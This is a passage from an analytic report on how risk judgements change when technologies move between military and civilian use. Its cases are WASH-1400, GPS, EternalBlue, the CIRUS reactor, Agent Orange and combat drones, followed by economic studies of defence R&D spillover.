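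The nuclear industry might have developed this method without the missile engineers. In 1953 General Electric's chief statistician at Hanford proposed almost the same idea, which was to combine the probabilities of a chain of small malfunctions. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) reports that the company gave up on getting realistic numbers after eight months, and in 1964 its staff admitted that they still couldn't build a working model. This suggests that the missile engineers supplied something the reactor engineers lacked. But General Electric was also short of computers and operating data, and both were easier to get by 1970.

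In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a full study. His team combined fault trees with event trees, which run in the opposite direction. An event tree starts from one mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward at each safeguard, depending on whether, for example, the emergency cooling starts or the containment holds. A fault tree supplies the chance of failure at each branch, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that accident. The NRC published the final report, the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400, in October 1975, 13 years after Bell's fault trees and 18 after Shippingport.

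AEC officials had expected the study to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The draft of August 1974 put the chance at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, about 60 times higher. With the thousand reactors planners then imagined, that meant a meltdown about every 17 years. The team also found that most accidents would do less harm than critics feared, and that the main dangers were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, whereas regulators had been concentrating on the sudden break of a very large pipe.

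The study met harsh criticism. Engineers had mostly used fault trees to compare one design with another, because an error in the data affects both designs and partly cancels out. The AEC wanted an absolute number to show the public, which is much harder to get, and its chairman told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. The method had moved to a new use without the limits that had kept it reliable in the old one, much as DDT had. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Hal Lewis concluded that the team had studied only two reactors, understated its uncertainties, and dealt poorly with fires and earthquakes, but the group strongly endorsed the method. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small leak combined with operator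 error, the kind of accident Rasmussen's team had pointed to, and the study's reputation recovered. The NRC later turned its staff course on the method into a handbook, following the Lewis group's advice to use the method more widely.

Most of this history comes from Thomas Wellock, the NRC's own historian, and Bartel's booklet is not an independent source because it draws on a lecture Wellock helped give. The two still disagree about which consultants produced which of the 1965 estimates. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a critique of how AI developers assess military AI, Khlaaf and West (2025) instead give most of the credit for risk analysis to Chauncey Starr, who worked on the atomic bomb and then on commercial reactors. Starr is best known for asking, in 1969, how much risk the public should accept, which is a separate question from how to calculate it. Either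 way, some of the standard tools for judging civilian risk came out of weapons work. Khlaaf and West add that military and civilian safety standards can set precedents for each other, so a lax standard could spread in the same way as a good one.

### GPS

GPS satellites broadcast timed radio signals that a receiver uses to calculate its position. The US Department of Defense built the system for its own forces. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS free of charge.

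US defence planners worried that an enemy might use accurate GPS signals to guide weapons, so they deliberately degraded the civilian signal, limiting its accuracy to about 100 metres. This practice, known as Selective Availability, became harder to justify over the 1990s because another part of the government, the Coast Guard, was broadcasting corrections that removed most of the error. President Clinton ended it on 1 May 2000, and civilian receivers immediately became up to ten times more accurate.

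Selective Availability, the deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal, did not address the growing hazard of civilian dependence on GPS. Armed forces expect enemies to jam their radios, so they train and buy equipment for it, but shipping companies don't habitually prepare this way. If a free signal is nearly always available, a company will eventually stop paying for older navigation aids it no longer uses. Losing the signal, which would once have been a nuisance, can then cause a ship to run aground. Ending the deliberate error made the signal more accurate and therefore more attractive, which probably reduced everyday navigation mistakes but increased the harm a long outage could do.

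In May 1998, a presidential directive told the Department of Transportation to assess the risks of relying on GPS for transportation. The department's research arm, the Volpe Center, produced *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001), which is dated 29 August 2001. The department released it on 10 September, more than three years after the directive. Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001) reported that government security concerns had delayed the report for many months. Those concerns are understandable, since attackers could also use a list of weak points, but the delay meant that civilian operators waited longer to learn about their own risks.

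The Volpe Center found that atmospheric effects, tall buildings, communications equipment and deliberate interference could all disrupt GPS signals, according to TruckingInfo's *DOT Reports on GPS Vulnerabilities*. It recommended a backup system or procedure for every safety-critical use. Civilians had been using GPS for years without the military's anti-jamming technology, and the center also recommended studying whether they could have it, according to Bulk Transporter's *Vulnerability of Transportation Infrastructure That Relies on GPS Is Assessed in Report*.

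This assessment came 18 years after Reagan promised civilians access to GPS, but only 16 months after the government ended Selective Availability, its deliberate degrading of the civilian signal. GPS was the best-timed of these reassessments because the government ordered the study two years before it improved the signal. In 2002, Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta announced a plan to maintain adequate backups wherever GPS was critical, according to AirTAP's *GPS Back-Up Plan* (2002). In 2010, the Coast Guard switched off Loran-C, a ground-based navigation network that could have served as a backup.

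### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a tool for breaking into computers that ran Microsoft Windows. Journalists and security researchers attribute it to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the US Department of Defense. In May 2017 the Washington Post reported that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw it exploited was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. They chose not to, which implies they judged the intelligence to be worth more than the risk of leaving the flaw open. That judgement could hold only while nobody else had the tool.

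In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the EternalBlue exploit online. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and demanded payment to release them. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England and forced the health service to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya followed in June and spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk. A former White House adviser later put the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya also spread in other ways, so EternalBlue accounts for only part of that sum.

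The NSA had chosen its targets and presumably tried to avoid detection. After the leak, people who didn't care whom they hit could copy the tool for free, and they were using it within a month. They didn't need a construction permit, and no factory had to change its production line, as factories had done for DDT.

EternalBlue does not fit the definition of spin-off well. The American and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on the Russian military, so on their account the tool passed from one state's intelligence service to those of two others. The flaw was in a civilian product from the start, and only the harm reached the civilian sector. A strict reader could leave the case out, but an assessor at the NSA who had counted only the agency's own use would have missed nearly all of the damage.

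The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw in its product or keep the flaw secret for intelligence work. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017, seven months after the leak. The charter requires officials to weigh the flaw's value to spies and police against how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much damage they could do with it.

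The charter is weaker evidence of a changed judgement than the DDT order or WASH-1400. The process had existed in unpublished form since at least 2010, so the NSA may already have reviewed the flaw under it. The charter allows exceptions and contains no reassessment of EternalBlue. It also covers only disclosure, although part of the problem in 2017 was that the agency had lost control of its own tool.

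### What chosen cases can show

The waiting times look precise, but each depends on where one starts and stops the clock.

| | Civilian use or exposure begins | New judgement | Wait | Another defensible count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DDT** | 1945 | Cancellation order, 1972 | 27 years | 18 years, to the first committee report |
| **Light-water reactors** | 1957 | WASH-1400, 1975 | 18 years | 10 years, to the Ergen report |
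| **GPS** | 1983 | Volpe Center assessment, 2001 | 18 years | 16 months, from the end of Selective Availability |
| **EternalBlue** | April 2017 | Published charter, November 2017 | 7 months | None, since an unpublished policy already existed |

The short wait at the bottom of the column more likely reflects the kind of harm than a trend toward faster reassessment. A locked hospital computer is obvious within minutes, while a pesticide can build up in birds for years before anyone is sure of the cause.

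These four cases show that a sound military judgement can become unsound in civilian use. They also suggest that people could have foreseen the problems. Scientists had doubts about DDT in the 1940s, AEC researchers published a grim accident study in the year Shippingport opened, and NSA officials had argued about their hacking tool before they lost it. However, people tend to remember the warnings that came true, and there were surely warnings about other technologies that came to nothing.

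These cases don't show how often a transfer invalidates an earlier risk judgement. Each was chosen because something went wrong or nearly did, and because someone documented it. A writer who wanted to show that transfers are harmless could have chosen the microwave oven and duct tape. Four failed risk judgements would be a failure rate of 40 percent if military technologies had entered civilian use 10 times, but 0.04 percent if they had done so 10,000 times, and the case histories would be the same. Choosing cases by outcome also leaves out transfers that made people safer. Fault-tree analysis is the only clear example here, and it was included because it was needed to explain WASH-1400.

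To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to list transfers without knowing how they turned out, and then follow all of them, including the unremarkable ones. The list could cover, for instance, every product that came out of one military laboratory in one decade.

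## Historical cases of civilian technology entering military use

A research reactor, a weedkiller and the hobby drone all went from civilian to military use. These cases were hand-picked, so they have the same limits as the spin-offs above. The drones also allow a different check, because three researchers published a forecast about them shortly before production rose sharply.

### The CIRUS reactor

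In April 1956 Canada agreed to build a research reactor in India as development aid. Canada would pay for the design, manufacture and supervision and train the first operators, while India would provide the site, labour and local materials, according to the archive entry *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). Canada and the United States each supplied half of the first uranium fuel, and the United States also supplied heavy water, which slows neutrons so that the reaction can continue. The reactor, which the Carnegie Endowment (2006) lists at 40 megawatts, started up in 1960.

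Any reactor of this type turns some of its uranium into plutonium. If the fuel stays in for a long time, part of the plutonium changes into a heavier form that makes bombs harder to design, so weapons makers take the fuel out early. As a rule of thumb, the reactor makes about a gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces for a day:

> 40 megawatts × 300 days × 1 gram = 12 kilograms a year

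Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* reports that Canadian experts gave American diplomats the same figure in the late 1960s. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

The suppliers knew all this but judged that India's written promise to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes would be enough. Canada had wanted inspections as well. According to a formerly secret American memorandum in the National Security Archive, Canada was too deeply involved in the project to insist on them by the time the negotiations reached the question.

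The promise of peaceful use was also ambiguous. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers seriously studied using nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas, and Indian officials argued that such an explosion counted as a peaceful purpose. In 1970 the United States told India in writing that it disagreed. India kept to its own interpretation, according to an American diplomat's cable on the day of India's 1974 nuclear test (Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*).

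Another warning came in 1968, when Canadian experts found that some fuel had spent so little time in the reactor that its plutonium would suit a weapon. In March 1972, though, the head of Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board told American diplomats that there was "no chance" of a test under India's leaders at the time, and that a device would take three or four years to prepare (US Embassy Canada, *India's Nuclear Intentions*, 1972). Some of his staff thought a year would be enough. According to the summary in the Digital Archive, they also pointed out that India had stopped publishing its plutonium statistics about 18 months earlier.

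On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the CIRUS research reactor. Since 1956 it had built a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel, using a chemical process that American scientists had described openly in the 1950s. It also had a stronger motive to build a bomb, because it had lost a border war to China in 1962 and China had tested a bomb in 1964.

The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, so a strict reader might not count it as military use. But in 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, said it had been a bomb. Commentators disagree about how much India deceived anyone. The Carnegie Endowment commentary says India cheated, but Schneider reviewed India's public statements about studying nuclear explosives and found "no dissimulation".

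#### The reassessment after 1974

The first new judgement came within about three months, in August, when American intelligence agencies concluded in *Special National Intelligence Estimate 4–1–74* (1974) that many countries would be able to make nuclear weapons in the 1980s, and that politics would mostly determine which of them did. Nobody had prepared an overall estimate since the 1960s, according to the archive's introduction to a fuller release of the same document, *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

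The agencies also examined why they had failed to foresee the test. Each had assumed that another was responsible for finding hard evidence, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. In June 1974 the American embassy in Ottawa told the State Department that no Canadian agency seemed to be planning a full post-mortem, and that knowledge might be lost for good. Canadian officials estimated India's stock of weapons-grade plutonium at 50 to 100 kilograms but said the estimate was little better than a guess. Some worried that people would come to see Canada's power reactors as a "do-it-yourself bomb kit".

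Nuclear exporters responded jointly by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required international inspections, known as safeguards, on exported nuclear equipment. However, the treaty did not cover know-how, and France, a major exporter, had not signed it. Seven exporting countries, including France and the Soviet Union, negotiated in secret and agreed on guidelines in autumn 1975. They promised restraint in selling the means to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and listed items that would always require safeguards. The American official George Vest thought the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing a weapon on its own. This account comes from the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

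The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates its creation to India's 1974 nuclear explosion, which it says demonstrated that technology transferred for peaceful purposes could be misused. Declassified papers show that an American committee had already proposed talks among suppliers in March 1974, eight weeks before the test, and that possible reactor sales to Egypt, Israel and Iran were also a concern. But one senior official complained that summer that non-proliferation had lost its high-level support under President Nixon, so the proposal might well have stalled without the test.

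The US Congress dealt with the ambiguous promise by passing the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which barred buyers from using American nuclear exports for any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. A country without nuclear weapons also had to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that used no imported parts, and would lose its American supplies if it exploded a device. The President could waive this cut-off, which applied only to explosions after the law took effect and so was not triggered by India's first test.

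The third reassessment, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, was a non-binding technical study that ran from 1977 to 1980. It involved 66 countries and 134 working-group meetings, according to Skjoldebrand's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*. India co-chaired one of the working groups. Skjoldebrand attributes the study to rising concern about proliferation and does not mention the Indian test, so the study's connection to CIRUS is looser than that of the suppliers' guidelines.

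For risk assessment, the most useful conclusion in *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980), a report to the American nuclear regulator, was that technical safeguards, such as making fuel too radioactive to handle, did a lot to prevent theft but little to prevent proliferation. Inspections mattered more, because a government that owns a reactor can remove the barriers a thief would have to get past.

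The suppliers' guidelines came 19 years after the aid agreement, but only about a year and a half after the test. The 1956 judgement was right about the physics, but the suppliers wrongly assumed that the government's intentions, and its reading of one phrase, would stay the same for the life of the reactor, which ran until 2010.

### The herbicide 2,4,5-T

2,4,5-T kills broad-leaved plants by imitating a growth hormone. American military scientists tested it as a possible crop-killing weapon during the Second World War, so it isn't a purely civilian invention. The war ended before anyone used it that way, and from the late 1940s farmers, foresters and railway companies sprayed it on brush and weeds.

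Regulators at the time mainly checked whether a pesticide would poison the person spraying it or leave residues on food. By these standards, 2,4,5-T seemed fairly safe. Regulators did not require tests for birth defects, which few people thought about before the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s.

In 1962 the US Air Force began spraying herbicides over South Vietnam to strip the forest that hid enemy troops and to destroy crops. From 1965 the main herbicide was Agent Orange, an equal mixture of 2,4,5-T and a related weedkiller, 2,4-D. When critics objected, American officials replied that farmers at home used the same chemicals. The ingredients were the same, but aircraft sprayed Agent Orange undiluted, at about 14 pounds of 2,4,5-T an acre, while ranchers commonly used a pound or two. The military spraying also exposed people without their consent, some of whom were pregnant.

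Making 2,4,5-T also produces small amounts of TCDD, a dioxin far more poisonous than the herbicide, and the amount rises if the reaction gets too hot. Chemical companies knew about the contaminant because it gave their workers a severe skin disease. In 1965, after an outbreak at one of its plants, Dow Chemical called other manufacturers together to discuss the problem. An assessor who treated "2,4,5-T" as one substance would have missed a hazard that varied with the factory and the batch.

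The study that changed opinion came from a civilian programme in which the National Cancer Institute hired a private firm, Bionetics Research Laboratories, to screen pesticides and industrial chemicals for long-term effects. The firm's scientists gave 2,4,5-T to pregnant mice and rats. More of the young died or had defects than in untreated litters. The defects included cystic kidneys in both species and cleft palates in mice. Officials had the results well before they became public in October 1969. By then, Saigon newspapers had already been reporting birth defects in sprayed areas. Promptly after the release, President Nixon's science adviser announced limits on the use of 2,4,5-T in Vietnam and at home.

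Dow objected that the sample was contaminated. It contained nearly 30 parts per million of dioxin, and Dow said its current product contained less than one. Government scientists repeated the tests with purer material. High doses still caused defects in mice, as did tiny doses of dioxin alone.

On 15 April 1970, three US government departments suspended the use of liquid 2,4,5-T around homes and on lakes, ponds and ditch banks, and moved to cancel its use on food crops. The Defense Department suspended Agent Orange the same day, about eight years after the first spraying in Vietnam and six months after the release of the animal study. Ranchers and foresters could still use 2,4,5-T until 1979, when an emergency suspension stopped most of the remaining uses. The government cancelled the rest in 1985.

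In 1970, the evidence that the chemical was dangerous came from laboratory animals, not from experience in Vietnam. Scientists from the American Association for the Advancement of Science surveyed the sprayed areas only later that year and could not establish whether herbicides had caused birth defects there. The war made the issue more urgent, because it gave journalists and senators a reason to care about a study that officials had been slow to release.

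Civilian regulators might have acted without the war. A federal commission on pesticides, which reported in December 1969, had the same animal data and also called for limits on exposure, and DDT was already a public controversy. The war probably brought the restrictions forward by months or a few years, a modest effect that still mattered for people living next to sprayed ditches. Good evidence on humans came much later, some of it from the war. In 1994 the US Institute of Medicine reviewed studies of veterans, factory workers and farmers and found sufficient evidence linking the herbicides used in Vietnam, or their dioxin, to several cancers.

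This transfer added a large new harm in Vietnam, but it may have slightly reduced the harm on American farms by exposing an existing mistake. An assessor of expected harm who counted only the new military use would have missed the second effect. That effect doesn't justify the spraying, because tests on mice had provided the same information.

### Small drones

The small drones that armies now use by the million began as toys and cameras. Soldiers first bought ready-made camera drones, mostly from the Chinese company DJI, to scout nearby ground. Later they adopted racing drones, called first-person view (FPV) drones because the pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Workshops attach an explosive to the drone, and the pilot flies it into a target. The motors, batteries, radio links and free flight-control software all came from hobbyist drone flying, as did many of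 the first pilots.

Before the war in Ukraine, civilian regulators worried mainly about accidents. In November 2015 a task force advising the US Federal Aviation Administration had to decide which drones were too light to need registration. It supposed that a drone fails once in 100 flight hours over an area with 10,000 people per square mile, or 0.0039 per square metre. Seen from above, each person is a target of 0.02 square metres. One in five is outdoors and unprotected, and a falling 250-gram drone has a 30 percent chance of killing anyone it hits:

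> 0.01 × 0.0039 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.00000005 deaths per flight hour

This is about one death in 20 million hours, and the agency adopted 250 grams as its threshold. The estimate was reasonable for its purpose, but it did not account for pilots who are trying to kill someone, and adjusting the failure rate would not change that. United Nations monitors later counted at least 395 civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025.

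In October 2016, a booby-trapped Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in Iraq. The clearest official change of position came from China, which makes most of the world's small drones. In July 2023 it announced export controls on some drones and parts, and its commerce ministry cited the growing risk of civilian drones being converted to military use. The controls took effect 18 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and nearly seven years after the deaths in Iraq. Trade disputes with the United States may also have influenced the controls, so they may not reflect concern about military use alone.

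#### A forecast and what happened to it

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, a chapter that covers only military AI, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) asked whether swarms of autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions within minutes to several years. They judged this unlikely in the near future, though they accepted that swarms could in principle inflict mass casualties on cities. In the preprint's abstract, they based this judgement on production limits and on costs that made swarms uncompetitive with existing weapons of mass destruction.

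For production, they used a 2019 estimate by the defence publisher Janes of how many military drones the world would buy in the next decade. The table lists it alongside official statements from the war and their figure for consumer drones.

| | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance drones, military purchases worldwide (Janes estimate) | more than 80,000 | a decade |
| Attack drones, military purchases worldwide (Janes estimate) | 2,000 | a decade |
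| Consumer drones, sales worldwide | about 5 million | 2020 |
| Drones of all types, deliveries to Russian forces (President Putin) | more than 1.5 million | 2024 |
| FPV drones, purchases by Ukraine's defence ministry | more than 1.5 million | 2024 |
| FPV drones, purchases planned by Ukraine's defence ministry | about 4.5 million | 2025 |

Putin also said that Russian troops received about 4,000 FPV drones a day in 2024. That daily figure is twice the number of attack drones Janes expected the whole world to buy in ten years. In October 2024 President Zelensky said that Ukrainian industry could make four million drones a year. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, and purchases aren't the same as deliveries. But even a tenth of the 2024 totals would exceed the Janes figure for the decade.

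Janes was counting a different product, the purpose-built military drone, which can cost millions of dollars. Its estimate may have been quite good for that market, but it was a mistake to infer from that market how many lethal drones the world could produce. Maas and colleagues wrote that catastrophic attacks could become possible if commercial supply chains all switched to weapons, and that states facing a near-equal enemy might increase production. But they gave more weight to the small military market, which they took as evidence that such attacks would be difficult for the next decade or so. Events made that premise out of date within about a year of publication, in the way they had described.

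That doesn't refute their conclusion, because they had other reasons for it, including lethality. If each drone kills at most one person, a million deaths require at least a million drones that reach their targets. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. With 70 percent failing, an attacker would need about 3.3 million, slightly more than the two armies' combined total for 2024. Yet all weapons together killed far fewer than a million people in Ukraine that year. Soldiers take cover, jam the radio link and shoot back, and pilots often aim at vehicles. People in an unprepared city would be easier targets, so the battlefield rate probably understates the danger to them. Heavier warheads could kill more people per drone, but Maas and colleagues point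 out that the supply of explosives would then become the limit.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimated the cost of a drone attack with 100,000 casualties by assuming that each drone cost $100 and had a 50 percent chance of success. The attack would take 200,000 drones and $20 million, which he doubled to $40 million to cover delivery. Ukraine budgeted about $2.6 billion for 4.5 million drones in 2025, or nearly $600 each. At that price and a 30 percent success rate, Aguirre's total rises to roughly $390 million. By one estimate, an American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs $48.5 million, and it could kill more people. A state that already has nuclear weapons therefore gains little from a drone swarm as a means of mass killing. The comparison is less reassuring about a state or group that cannot get nuclear material but can buy motors and batteries.

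Most of the drones in the table also need a pilot, whereas the forecast was about weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. Software can now keep some of these drones on a target after jamming cuts the link, but a person has usually chosen the target first. Three million piloted drones are therefore evidence about factories and supply chains, but only weak evidence about swarms.

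Delivery remains the hardest part. A typical battery-powered FPV drone flies 10 to 20 kilometres, so an attacker has to bring it close to the target. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine did this deep inside Russia, launching drones from trucks parked near air bases, one of them in Siberia. According to Zelensky, the operation used 117 drones and took more than 18 months to prepare.

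## What statistical studies show about spin-off

Economists try to avoid the bias of hand-picked cases by looking for effects in a fuller record, such as the research spending of whole industries or all the patents in a class. Most of their studies of spin-off use data on spending, while the studies of AI mostly use documents and provide weaker evidence.

### Defence budgets and private research

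In 2016 the US government spent $78.1 billion on defence research and development (R&D), 57 percent of all the R&D it funded. Spending on this scale could help civilian industry, since a firm can use a laboratory built for a missile contract on other projects. It could also do harm, because good engineers are scarce and an arms programme may hire them away. Economists call it crowding in when public research leads firms to do more research of their own, and crowding out when it leads them to do less.

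Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested which effect is larger. Their main data cover 26 industries in 26 OECD countries from 1987 to 2009. For each industry, they split business R&D into the part businesses funded themselves and the part the government funded. They also used records of about 12,500 French firms from 1980 to 2015 to compare the same firm before and after it received a subsidy.

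A simple comparison of public and private research could mislead. It overstates the effect of subsidies if governments fund industries that are already booming, where private research would have risen anyway, and understates it if they fund failing ones. Moretti and his co-authors therefore needed changes in public research that were unrelated to an industry's prospects. Defence budgets provide some, because they depend mostly on wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government. American defence research grew under President Reagan, shrank after the Cold War and grew again after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

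Their method uses what statisticians call an instrument, a variable that changes the suspected cause but has no other route to the outcome. The instrument here is the defence research money that an industry could expect to get:

> Predicted defence research = the country's defence research budget × the industry's expected share

They based the expected share on how the United States and France had divided their own defence research the year before, and gave more weight to whichever of the two a country's patents resembled more. Suppose a budget grows by $100 million, and the expected shares are 40 percent for aerospace and 1 percent for textiles. (These figures are invented.) The prediction rises by $40 million for aerospace and $1 million for textiles, no matter how ministers actually divide the money. This keeps most favouritism out of the calculation, which then has two steps:

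1. They measured how closely public research follows the prediction. When predicted defence research rises by 10 percent, all government-funded research in the industry rises by about 1 percent.
2. They took only the part of public research that follows the prediction, and measured how private research responds a year later. Each extra 1 percent of public research brings about 0.5 percent more private research.

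A 10 percent increase in government-funded research raises private research by 5 to 6 percent. In the longer working-paper version of their study, Moretti and colleagues prefer an estimate of 5.2 percent, with a margin of error from about 1 to 9 percent, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. They estimate that $3.0 billion of defence R&D in the American aerospace industry in 2002 led firms to spend another $1.9 billion of their own.

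They also found small gains in total factor productivity, which is how much firms produce from a given amount of labour and equipment. US defence R&D grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, which they estimate added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. For French firms, the productivity estimates from the same method were too imprecise to be of much use. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries. When the United States spends more on chemicals research, for example, German chemical firms do more too. This is a spillover in the strict sense, because the German firms didn't pay for the American research.

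A war also brings more orders for weapons, so firms might do more research simply because they expect to sell more. Moretti and colleagues tested this by looking at military wages and at military purchases other than research. Neither predicted private research, which suggests that expected sales aren't the main explanation. The results were similar when they also accounted for tax credits, business taxes and the politics of the party in power.

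Another weakness, which is harder to remove, is that most changes in the instrument affect a whole country at once. When Moretti and colleagues tried to control for everything else that changed in each country each year, the instrument became too weak to use. Something else that tends to happen when defence budgets rise could therefore explain part of the result.

Crowding in is also different from spin-off. "Private" research here means research that a business paid for, whatever its purpose, so an aerospace firm's own spending on a better missile counts towards the 5 percent. Presumably some of the extra research is civilian, but the data don't show how much. The main estimate could also miss spin-off from one industry to another, as when radar technology ends up in kitchen appliances.

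### Productivity over fifteen years

In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Fieldhouse and Mertens studied the American economy from 1948 to 2021 and separated defence research from the rest. They listed 257 large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies, and read presidents' speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each one. They dropped 46 changes that were reactions to the state of the economy, then followed productivity for up to 15 years after each of the others, which Congress had made for reasons such as catching up with Soviet missiles or reducing deaths from cancer.

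An increase in non-defence research that raised the government's total stock of research by 1 percent eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent, though the gain took eight years or more to become clear. The estimated rate of return on this research was 140 to 210 percent.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found that productivity rose between roughly the second and eighth years after an increase in defence research, then fell back. They found little evidence of a lasting gain within 15 years, but their defence estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. They suggest that secrecy slows the spread of military technology. The kind of work may matter too. At the peak, 66 cents of each extra dollar of defence research went on development, which mostly means making or improving particular products. A larger share of non-defence increases went to basic research, which is useful to more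 people.

Timing explains part of the apparent conflict with Moretti and colleagues, who compared private research with public research one year earlier. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that private research rose at first. For each dollar added to the stock of defence research, the private research stock was up to 85 cents higher after about five years, but it later fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. A comparison one year ahead would miss this later fall.

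The productivity results are harder to reconcile, and other economists also disagree about them. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), who found that increases in US military spending raise productivity in the long run and attribute the gain to the research part of that spending.

A fifteen-year window may also be too short, since it would have ended just as the microwave oven became profitable.

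The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied a wartime programme over a longer period. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid firms and universities to work on radar, penicillin and other urgent problems. Gross and Sampat compared later patenting in the places and technologies where this money had produced many inventions with patenting where it had produced few. The differences in patenting lasted until at least the 1970s. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite the study as evidence that wartime research fuelled the growth of postwar technology clusters.

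The wartime research programme is good evidence that military research can have large civilian effects decades later. It is weaker evidence about the effects of an ordinary defence budget, because the wartime office paid for much work with obvious peacetime uses, such as penicillin, and the government released many of the results after the war.

### The space race

What came out of the Moon landings is a useful comparison, though it isn't spin-off in the strict sense because NASA is a civilian agency. NASA hired many of the same contractors as the armed forces and paid them to build particular machines, and its purpose was to beat the Soviet Union.

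Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, concluded that the space programme had only modest economic effects. Their main difficulty was that NASA chose the most capable firms it could find, and these might have grown anyway. To address this, they used declassified CIA reports on the technologies that the Soviet Union was using in space. They compared the wording of these reports with American patents from before 1958 to identify the places and industries that already had relevant skills when the space race began. Soviet engineers had chosen those technologies to suit their own programme, regardless of how American firms were likely to grow. Kantor and Whalley then compared manufacturing in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

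Output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing grew more in places that already had the skills. In the working-paper version, Kantor and Whalley estimate that each dollar NASA paid to contractors raised local manufacturing output by about $1.60. That is no better than ordinary government spending, for which they cite other economists' estimates of $1.80 to $2.00. The spread of new technology to neighbouring firms should also have made those firms more productive, but Kantor and Whalley detected no such effect. In a news release from Florida State University (2026), Kantor said that the economic outcomes were "far more targeted and mission-driven than people often assume".

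Fieldhouse and Mertens, however, found that increases in NASA's budget alone raised national productivity about as much as other non-defence research did. Both results could be right, because Kantor and Whalley looked for gains only in manufacturing near the contractors. They warn that they would miss the effects of NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, and any effects farther away. For example, an airline's gains from a new navigation method on the other side of the country wouldn't appear in their data. Fieldhouse and Mertens could detect those gains in the national figures, but they couldn't identify the technology that caused them.

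### Air Force grants

The studies above treat all military research alike. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of soliciting it. The US Air Force gives research grants to small firms through its Small Business Innovation Research programme. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specifies in detail what it wants. One was for an affordable, durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

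Three evaluators score each proposal, and the Air Force ranks the proposals and funds those above a cutoff. A firm that narrowly wins is probably very similar to one that narrowly loses, so any large difference between them afterwards is likely to come from the award. Howell and colleagues used this comparison to study 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant before. They followed the firms until early 2023.

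| Outcome for the firm | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a military contract outside the grant programme | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No increase |
| Gets venture capital | 12 points more likely | No increase |
| Gets a patent | 8.9 points more likely | No increase |
| Wins another grant from the same programme | No effect | More likely |

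These are large effects. The average firm in the sample had only about a 7 percent chance of getting venture capital.

The open competitions attracted firms that were younger and more often based in places like Silicon Valley, so the results might have reflected differences in the applicants rather than the rules. Howell and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. Open awards also helped firms that had earlier applied to conventional competitions, and less specific conventional topics led to more patenting than specific ones. Two of the four authors had links to the sponsor, since Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell held an unpaid position at the Defense Department for the research. But the Air Force's ranking determined who won, which left the researchers little room to bias the comparison.

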